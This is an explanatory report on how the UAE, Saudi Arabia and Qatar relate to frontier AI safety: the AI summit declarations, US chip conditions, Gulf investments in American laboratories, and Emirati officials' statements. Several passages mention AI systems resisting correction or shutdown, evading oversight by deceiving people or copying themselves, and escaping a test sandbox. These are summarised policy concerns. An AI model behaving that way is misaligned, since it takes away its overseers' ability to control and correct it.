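# The Gulf states and frontier AI safety: summits, company commitments, research and the conditions on US chips

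## What is frontier AI safety, and why do the Gulf states matter to it?

Frontier AI safety is the study and practice of preventing the most capable AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or plays chess. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is. Most frontier models come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

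The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar matter to frontier AI safety because they build models, they host data centres full of American chips, and their state funds own shares in the leading American laboratories. The US government attaches security conditions to the chips it lets the region buy, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has published its own safety framework. It is hard to tell from outside whether steps like G42's come from worry about a catastrophe, a wish for standing and chips, or both.

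### The risks

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large-scale harm, chiefly in one of three ways. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry could guide someone without that training through making a pathogen or nerve agent, so many more people could attempt it. A model that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them could help an attacker shut down hospitals or a power grid. An AI system might also act outside human control, pursuing aims its developers never intended and resisting attempts to correct it or switch it off.

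At least one laboratory now describes such risks to its investors, who include Gulf funds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company told investors that a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could cause damages too large for it to insure. It also wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks such an incident likely, because lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, and the risk factors in this one run to about 94 pages.

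Developers who take these risks seriously typically test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. These developers also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot take them back afterwards.

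### What frontier safety leaves out

The term "AI ethics" usually covers harms that ordinary AI systems do to individuals and groups, such as a hiring program that marks down women, a camera network that tracks people without their consent, or a chatbot that replaces call centre staff. These harms already happen and don't require a frontier model. Many national AI charters address them under headings such as fairness, privacy and transparency. A government can fully comply with such a charter without checking whether a model can help someone make a virus.

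Chip security is a separate field from AI safety. It mainly aims to prevent diversion, which is the transfer of controlled chips, or of access to them, to a buyer or country that the exporter has not approved. The United States is most concerned about diversion to China. Success in one field does not guarantee success in the other, so a well-guarded data centre can still run a dangerous model. The two overlap in protecting model weights, because a thief who gets into a data centre may want the weights or the chips.

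Official statements are often vague about which risks they cover. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the two governments promised that a new data centre in Abu Dhabi would meet "robust US security standards", alongside "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. "Responsibly" could refer to those risks, to privacy, or to nothing specific.

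### Developer, host and investor

The Gulf states' own models are some way behind the frontier. The UAE's include Jais, an Arabic-English model from G42's subsidiary Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). K2 Think, released in September 2025, has 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released that January, has 671 billion. The difference in size gives a rough idea of the gap in ability. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, seems to expect the gap between leaders and followers to last. Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that he foresees "a few predominant models in the world". He also said that the UAE exports its models to countries that cannot build their own. The UAE's role as a developer therefore matters somewhat for safety even below the frontier,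 because its choices about what to test and what to release with open weights affect the countries that use its models.

The Gulf's role as a host is much larger, though far more capacity is planned than is now running. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, as the largest such deployment outside the United States. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full load, the campus would add demand equal to a quarter of the UAE's present electricity use, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and news reports often confuse it with the whole campus. The National reports that the later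 phases are still only plans.

Khazna, the data-centre operator building on the campus, had about 300 megawatts in operation across the UAE in August 2026 and almost 370 more under construction or commissioning, its chief commercial officer said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The running capacity is in older data centres outside the campus and equals 6 per cent of what the campus alone is meant to reach. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Stargate UAE itself had no capacity running in November 2026, and projects 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for about January 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so some of the buildings may be further along than it estimates.

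The plan may change. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. G42 replied the work was progressing as planned.

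Even the first phase would matter for frontier safety. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to hold computing power equal to about two million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measure. It names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* places the project within the company's plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". If OpenAI runs its best models there, the security of their weights will depend partly on guards, engineers and officials in Abu Dhabi.

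Saudi Arabia is building on a smaller scale so far. Humain, its national AI company, wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, but its recent deals are much smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a plan for 84 megawatts, of which 50 is to go to an unnamed American customer. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that a Saudi state fund agreed in November 2026 to finance chips for about 25 megawatts.

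The Gulf states have already done very well as investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of the shares' first day of trading in November 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). MGX still holds the shares, so it could lose that gain. It also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, while the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain in xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Abu Dhabi therefore stands to profit whichever of the three rival laboratories comes out ahead. But the Gulf investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

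### Who controls what

Eleven bodies come up again and again in this subject.

| Country | Body | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42 | Builds data centres and AI models | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser |
| UAE | MGX | Invests in AI companies and data centres | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it; G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, founded it in 2024 |
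| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Does applied research; makes the Falcon models | Its parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body |
| UAE | MBZUAI | Teaches and researches AI | The government of Abu Dhabi, which founded it |
| UAE | AI minister's office | Makes federal AI policy | Omar Al Olama, under the prime minister |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | Sets national data and AI policy | The prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman |
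| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Builds data centres; develops ALLaM, an Arabic model | Public Investment Fund (51 per cent) and Saudi Aramco (49 per cent); the crown prince chairs it |
| Saudi Arabia | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) | Teaches and researches science and engineering | The Saudi state, through a board of trustees |
| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Invests the state's wealth | The Qatari state |
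| Qatar | Qai | Develops AI services and infrastructure | QIA, its parent |
| Qatar | Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) | Does computing research; makes Fanar, an Arabic model | Hamad Bin Khalifa University, part of the state-backed Qatar Foundation |

The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, was Humain's sole owner until 1 November 2026, when Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of a 49% stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The change makes little difference to who is in charge, since the Saudi state controls both shareholders.

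Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, attended the October 2026 meeting. MGX has also brought in other money, and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) puts its fund at $49 billion. Because Tahnoon both controls G42 and holds state office, a safety promise by G42 is closer to a promise by the state than a similar one from an American company would be, but it is difficult to imagine an Emirati regulator punishing G42 for breaking it.

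Al Olama is outside that chain. He belongs to the federal government, whose prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, while G42, MGX, TII and MBZUAI are all Abu Dhabi institutions. His statements about AI risk represent the UAE's cabinet and do not oblige G42 to test a model.

### Telling concern from positioning

A government that fears a catastrophe and a government that only wants American chips might sign the same declaration. The signature is evidence of that fear only if the first government was more likely to sign than the second. Similarly, the economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn something from a degree because weaker candidates find it harder to earn. Four tests follow from this reasoning, and they are worth applying only to acts that concern catastrophic risk.

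**Did the act require a sacrifice?** Signing a statement of principle requires almost none, unlike delaying a model or turning away a customer. Any sacrifice also has to be weighed against what the state got in return. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. That was a real sacrifice, but it mostly shows how much the UAE wanted the chips.

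G42 and Microsoft signed an assurance agreement in 2024 that "sets binding standards" on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 is also piloting the Common Operating Picture (COP), a system for showing US partners where its American chips are and who uses them. The embassy quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, describing the COP as "a voluntary framework". A company may adopt a voluntary measure sincerely, but nobody can stop it from dropping the measure in a bad year.

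**Can outsiders check it?** The embassy says the first capacity on the Abu Dhabi campus will be 500 megawatts in 2026, while OpenAI, Khazna and Reuters all say 200. Outsiders can roughly check construction by satellite, and Epoch AI's image from November 2025 shows two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of others. But to check whether a company tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons, they need published results or access to the model. The embassy describes the COP as being for US partners, so researchers, journalists and other governments have to rely on Washington's account.

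**Would it have happened without a foreign demand?** This is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without American pressure. The dates help a little. The UAE appointed its AI minister in 2017 and founded MBZUAI in 2019, years before Washington began to restrict sales of advanced chips to the Gulf in 2023, so neither was a condition of a chip licence. But neither was a response to catastrophic risk, and both fit a plan to move the economy away from oil. The security standards of May 2025, by contrast, came in the same agreement as the data centre. American pressure is easing, and in July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted category for exports. If G42 keeps up a safeguard after Washington has stopped asking for it, that would be much better evidence of concern than the same safeguard was before.

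The four tests cannot prove whether an act is sincere or selfish, and often both motives call for the same thing. The locks, staff checks and usage logs that stop a Chinese buyer from reaching G42's chips also make it harder to steal the weights of a dangerous model. MGX would lose a lot of money if Anthropic caused the incident described in its prospectus, so Abu Dhabi has a commercial reason to want careful laboratories, though it also has one to want fast-growing ones. Engineers can cite a safety policy when a manager wants to skip a test, even if the company published it to impress Washington. People involved in the same work may also have different motives. A researcher at MBZUAI may study a risk because she thinks it is serious, while the officials who fund her laboratory want a university that Americans respect.

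## What have the Gulf states signed at the international AI summits?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023 and published a joint text at each. The UAE endorsed all four texts, Saudi Arabia three and Qatar none. The texts are political declarations, not treaties, so they are not legally binding. The first two deal directly with catastrophic risk, while the fourth does not contain the word "risk".

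| Summit | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Gravest harm named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Yes | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Risks to "information integrity" |
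| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None |

### The lists and the delegations

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The list appears under the words "The countries represented were", so it is hard to tell agreement with the text from attendance. A country could also join later, as New Zealand did in October 2024. Qatar is not on the list, even in the version that the British government updated in February 2025.

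The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired, produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), came from the European Union and ten countries: the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The Gulf states were probably absent because the guest list was short, not because they refused to sign. Ministers from a larger group met the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) names 27 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not China, which had attended the Bletchley summit.

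Qatar also sent a delegation to Seoul, led by its communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, for a forum on the same two days, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Qatar Participates in Global Forum on AI Safety* (2024). He joined a roundtable on sharing the benefits of AI and met his Korean counterpart to discuss working together. The ministry called the event a platform for showing Qatar's achievements in AI. Its account covers safety only in general terms, and Qatar is not among the countries in the ministers' statement.

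All three states sent senior people to Paris or dealt with the French in the days before, but only the UAE signed the summit statement. The Saudi foreign minister led a delegation that included Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of SDAIA (Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Al Mannai went for Qatar and discussed digital cooperation there with Kuwait's communications minister, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait and Qatar Discuss Strengthening Cooperation in AI and Digital Technology* (2025). The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French president's office, the Élysée, lists the same 60 in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Neither list includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The Élysée said on the day that more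 countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

Saudi Arabia did not sign the Paris text, which is odd given that it sent its foreign minister. It may have disliked the language on rights. It had accepted references to human rights at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris text also mentions gender equality, which the earlier two do not. Or it may have followed the United States, which refused to sign, although the UAE also depends on the United States for chips and did sign. A year later Saudi Arabia endorsed the New Delhi text. That decision fits both explanations, because the text does not mention human rights or gender and the United States endorsed it too.

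For New Delhi, the reported number of endorsers depends on the date of the count, because several states joined after the summit. The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Saudi Arabia (number 70), the UAE (number 86) and Oman, but not Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain. A figure of 58 countries also circulated in the Gulf press, but it refers to a separate statement endorsed by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group with 58 members that met on the sidelines (Gulf News, *58 nations back AI cooperation push at global summit*).

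The UAE sent its most senior known delegation to New Delhi. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, led it on behalf of his father, the president, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi*. The office gave the aims as international cooperation, partnerships for sustainable development and faster adoption of AI, and also mentioned sessions on the global governance of AI. The delegation included Al Olama, the AI minister; Faisal Al Bannai, the president's adviser on advanced technology; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority; and the head of the emirate's health department, according to the office's *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi arrives*. A delegation like this can agree investments and health projects as well as discuss safety, so its seniority shows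 that Abu Dhabi cares about AI but not which part of AI it cares about.

### From catastrophic harm to access

At Bletchley, governments agreed for the first time that frontier models could cause a catastrophe. They defined frontier AI to include general-purpose models and some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. They named two sources of risk, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They thought these risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict.

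Governments committed to much less in the Bletchley Declaration than this description of the danger might suggest, and could meet most of their commitments by attending the next meeting and funding some research. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances" but were to include tests for models and more public-sector expertise. Developers of unusually powerful systems were to carry "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

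The ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, but described them much more specifically. A model might meaningfully help people outside any government to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Officials can turn these descriptions into tests much more easily than they can "catastrophic harm". The ministers left out cyberattacks, although the Bletchley text had singled out cybersecurity six months earlier.

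In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and the other signatories also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries. The wording covers the use of models as well as their development, so it applies in the Gulf even if no frontier model is ever built there, because people in Dubai and Riyadh use American ones. The ministers recognised a narrower role in promoting outside evaluation, limited to frontier models that are developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks. The UAE could fairly argue that Jais and K2 Think are too far behind to qualify.

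In the most demanding part of the Seoul statement, the ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit nine months later. The British government announced the agreement as a *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies, including G42 and TII, made related promises in Seoul.

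The Paris statement contains no such proposals. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to "information integrity", meaning roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The word "risks" occurs only in that sentence. The text does not mention weapons, loss of control or the frontier, and most of it concerns other matters, such as narrowing the digital divide, open models, jobs and the energy AI consumes. It does not withdraw the Seoul promises, but it also does not mention the deadline the governments had set for themselves.

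The New Delhi declaration goes further in the same direction. In a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They supported voluntary measures led by industry, and a shared online collection of tools and tests called the Trusted AI Commons. The words "safety", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. A government could cite the phrase "appropriate policy frameworks" to justify testing models for knowledge of biological weapons, but a government with no interest in such tests could also sign.

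Governments included access and growth in the summit texts from the start, but they later stopped writing about catastrophe alongside them. At Bletchley, they wrote about bridging the digital divide, helping developing countries to build AI capacity, and regulating in a "pro-innovation and proportionate" way. In Seoul, innovation and inclusivity each got a section as long as many safety texts. In Paris, access came first in the list of priorities, and in New Delhi, the first section after the preamble was "Democratizing AI Resources".

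### Leading or following?

The simplest explanation for the change is that each host wrote about what it wanted. France wanted investment, and it got more than €109 billion in commitments, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. India hosted the first summit of the series outside the rich world and organised it around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and AI for economic growth. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier, which gave it an early chance to steer the subject towards development.

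The Gulf states had good reasons to welcome this. Days before the Paris summit, the UAE's president met Emmanuel Macron and the two countries signed a framework for cooperation on AI, which covers data centres and training, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Emmanuel Macron in Paris to discuss AI collaboration* (2025). The UAE therefore had business with the summit's host that was unrelated to catastrophic risk. A country that exports AI models and sells computing power also gains when ninety governments agree that everyone should have access to both.

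Alghamdi told a session at the Paris summit that Saudi Arabia had offered "a pioneering model" for AI governance in its region and globally, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). In July 2026, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Al Mannai announced that Qatar was launching a Global Alliance for AI Ethics, as Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* reports. Qatar is evidently willing to launch international AI initiatives, so a lack of interest in AI does not explain its absence from the four summit texts.

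None of this shows that a Gulf state changed the wording of any declaration. The UAE signed the Seoul statement, which had a passage on biological weapons, and then the New Delhi declaration, which had none, so it seems to accept the host's text rather than argue over it. The nine countries that founded a platform for public-interest AI in Paris included Kenya, Morocco, Chile and Nigeria but no Gulf state, according to a footnote in the Élysée's text. Governments negotiate these texts in private, so Emirati or Saudi officials may have lobbied for more on growth and less on danger. But France and India had enough reason to make that change without them, and the Gulf states most likely followed and were comfortable doing so.

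The signatures are therefore poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. Eighteen countries besides the UAE, ranging from Canada to Rwanda, appear on all four lists, if New Zealand's late addition to the Bletchley list counts. The New Delhi list is even weaker evidence, because it includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Those governments disagree widely, so a text they can all accept is little evidence of what any one of them thinks.

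Paris is more interesting because the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit about "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, according to CSIS. Britain, which had worried publicly about catastrophic risk, therefore stayed out partly because it found the text too weak. The UAE's decision to sign is perhaps slight evidence that it did not share the British objection, but only slight, because Canada, Japan and other countries with their own safety institutes signed too.

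The Bletchley and Seoul texts also put the UAE and Saudi Arabia on record as accepting that AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could itself escape human oversight. Neither government can now easily dismiss these dangers as science fiction. A critic in either country, or an engineer at G42 who wants time to run a test, can quote the statement that the minister endorsed.

### Expert bodies

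Between summits, expert bodies do much of the work on catastrophic risk, and the Gulf is less visible in them. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and the other signatories in Seoul noted its interim version and resolved to support later ones. Governments nominate people to a panel that advises the writers. For the first full edition, from January 2025, the UAE nominated someone from its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and Saudi Arabia nominated someone from SDAIA, while Qatar had no nominee.

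A government with a seat on the panel sees the evidence early and can comment on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what the report includes. The panel is a reasonable place for a government to learn about frontier risk, though membership does not show that the government agrees with the report or has acted on it. Both nominees came from bodies that promote AI as well as oversee it, as is common among the other members.

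The UAE and the other signatories of the Paris statement reaffirmed a commitment to set up the UN's own scientific panel on AI, along with the Global Dialogue at which Qatar launched its alliance. The panel's job is to assess evidence about AI in general, so the UAE's support for it is not specific to catastrophic risk.

The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a working group on testing frontier models. The institutes are government bodies that examine models for dangerous abilities, often with access that developers grant before release. The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which was agreed by the same ten countries and the European Union that agreed the leaders' declaration. When the network began work in November 2024, no Gulf state was a member, and none had a national AI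 safety institute.

The UAE's absence from the network is harder to blame on the guest list. Kenya was a founding member, although it had not been among the leaders in Seoul and does not build frontier models. The UAE has far more money, more computing power and its own AI university. At the ministers' meeting in Seoul, it had also agreed to share good practice and test data "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that lets a country without an institute take part. An institute with a few dozen staff would be a small expense for Abu Dhabi and would produce test results that outsiders can read, which the summit declarations do not.

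### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

The UAE will soon have much more say over these texts. It is co-chair of the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and it will host the following one in 2028. India also co-chaired a summit, in Paris, before hosting one in New Delhi. A co-chair helps the host choose the subjects, settle the guest list and win support for a joint text. The host normally also writes the first draft, and most delegations argue over its wording instead of proposing their own.

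The earlier summits suggest what a host can add. Britain made frontier AI the subject of the first meeting, France put energy on the agenda for the first time, and India built its declaration around its seven themes. Hosts can also leave things out. The thresholds promised in Seoul disappeared in Paris, and no government had to announce that it had dropped them. Military AI has been missing from every summit. According to a footnote to the French text, the Paris statement covers only civilian uses, as at previous summits. A host is unlikely to be able to change this alone, because many of the armed forces adopting AI belong to participating countries.

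A host cannot make anyone sign, and the United States and Britain refused to when France was the host. A host that wants many signatories therefore has a strong reason to keep the text vague. This pressure may be greater for the UAE than for most hosts, because it needs American chips and would probably not want the American delegation to walk out of a summit it was hosting. A host also cannot stop companies, researchers or other governments from holding their own events on a subject that the main programme ignores.

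The UAE also has its own interests in what the text leaves out. Limits on releasing open-weight models would affect TII and MBZUAI, which release them. Rules on how data centres protect model weights would apply to G42's campus, and promises to slow the development of dangerous models could reduce the value of MGX's shares in three laboratories. These interests could sway even sincere Emirati officials, because people tend to find the arguments for their own side more convincing. Switzerland can balance this in 2027, but the UAE will lead the drafting in 2028.

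The 2028 draft will be better evidence of the UAE's priorities than any of its four signatures. The Seoul thresholds are the obvious item to look for. Ministers have already agreed in principle that governments should help identify the level of danger at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but nobody has presented the proposals due in 2025. Unlike another declaration on access and growth, reviving the thresholds would risk some goodwill, because the UAE would be asking Washington and the laboratories in which Abu Dhabi owns shares to accept something they have since been able to avoid.

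## What do UAE leaders say about catastrophic AI risk, and what do they do at home?

Two Emirati officials spoke about the dangers of advanced AI in October 2026. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, asked governments to prevent catastrophes and to set a deadline for global rules. Faisal Al Bannai, the president's adviser on advanced technology, wanted independent bodies to test frontier models. At home, the government has mostly made rules for its own use of AI. Some are careful, but none that officials have described would require anyone to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

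### Al Olama's first nine years

Al Olama became the world's first AI minister in October 2017, at 27. He has since said that the government concentrated on computer vision and self-driving cars in 2017, on large language models from 2022, and then on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). It now reviews its AI plans every six months instead of every year, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). Frontier models as the Bletchley Declaration describes them did not exist in 2017, so it would be unfair to expect much about them in his early speeches.

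For most of his time in office, Al Olama seems to have worried more about the UAE missing out on AI than about AI causing a disaster. In 2024 he told Time magazine that the Middle East had once over-regulated the printing press by banning it for 200 years. Historians dispute how complete the Ottoman ban was, but his point was that rules can also do lasting harm. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, he argued that governments should use AI to improve people's quality of life and let productivity follow. He added that people would trust the technology only if they saw that it served them (Badam, 2025, *Goal of AI should be to improve quality of life*).

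His warnings in the first half of 2026 were about falling behind. On a podcast in January, he said people who specialise in one skill will lose to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *UAE AI minister's warning on tech vs humans*. In May he told federal officials that governments slow to adopt AI agents faced "a widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026).

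In July 2026 Al Olama represented the UAE's president at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He told delegates that the world could avoid a tyrannical AI and that access to the technology and its infrastructure should come first (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). The concern here is who controls AI. Wider access may well limit the power of a few companies or states, but it won't stop a model from helping someone make a nerve agent, and it could let more people use that model.

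He also asked governments to stop regulating the technology itself and instead govern its "impact and outcomes", paying less attention to individual models, according to Zawya's *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) adds that he wanted countries to measure success by how much people trust their AI, not only by who owns the most advanced models.

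Governing AI by its outcomes works well enough for ordinary uses. If a hiring program marks down women, a regulator can order the company to fix it and compensate them. But if a model guides someone through making a pathogen, a regulator who waits for the outcome will be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Frontier safety therefore depends heavily on examining individual models before people use them. The UAE had accepted this in Seoul in 2024, when its minister agreed to help identify the thresholds at which a model's risk becomes severe, but Al Olama's speech in Geneva leaned toward governing outcomes instead.

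As late as 21 September 2026, he told a business audience in Dubai that too much attention to regulation can overshadow what AI does for people. Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026) also reports that he wanted the UAE to have better access to technology than other countries.

### The remarks of 14 October 2026

Three weeks later, on a World Economic Forum panel in Dubai about trust in AI agents, Al Olama sounded much more worried. As Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes'*, he called on governments to minimise catastrophic events and on the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems. He also raised the fear of an AI getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. This fear about loss of control was the closest he came that day to the risks in the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

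But his priority was autonomous weapons. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reports that he wanted clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or to launch weapons, including missiles and warheads. He asked countries to move from discussion to commitments with fixed dates, starting with the most dangerous uses. He also wanted clear standards for holding AI companies to account, and said that they shared responsibility for safety with governments.

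Autonomous weapons overlap only partly with frontier risk. An army could build a drone that selects its own targets using a small, specialised program rather than a frontier model. The danger also comes from commanders choosing to hand over control, whereas the ministers in Seoul were concerned about models that slip out of control or give dangerous help to people outside any government. The two problems overlap when an AI system can launch a warhead, because a mistake could kill a very large number of people whether or not the system was a frontier model. A ban on such systems would be valuable, but a laboratory could comply with it and still release a model that could help someone make a virus.

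In an earlier speech, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, dealt with misuse more directly. He told a UN disarmament conference in March 2025 that armed groups already own ballistic technologies that some states lack, and that AI used by companies and governments could one day reach "the wrong hands" too. He wanted transparency and controls without paranoia, according to Stickings (2025), in *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands*. Sharaf didn't specify which controls. His concern resembles the passage in the Seoul statement about people outside government acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

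Al Olama said of slowing AI development, "That train has left the station," and pointed to the US president's determination not to lose a race with China, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that he thought the same rivalry made an agreement on weapons difficult, because a country that accepts limits its adversary refuses is at a disadvantage. He still thought governments should overcome the rivalry over weapons by setting a deadline, but he took the rivalry over the pace of development as settled.

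There is a reasonable defence of the difference. Almost everyone agrees that a machine should not decide by itself to kill, he said, but there is no such agreement about how fast laboratories should go. A government can also ban one kind of weapon and keep the rest of the technology. But slowing down would also be worse for the UAE, because it is building data centres on the expectation that demand for frontier models will keep growing. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said at the Dubai AI Festival that he wants the country to go from exporting energy to exporting intelligence, The National reports. A weapons treaty would affect that plan much less, although it might still hurt EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group, which makes attack drones.

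Al Olama's stated reason for acting was partly to protect AI's reputation. Emarat Al Youm reports him warning that a single error could destroy trust in AI built over years. The government wants people to use AI everywhere, so protecting that trust gives it a lasting reason to prevent accidents the public would notice. It is a weaker reason to study a danger that has not yet caused an accident. His argument wasn't purely commercial, because he also said that no dollar value can be put on human life and that economic gains don't justify harming people.

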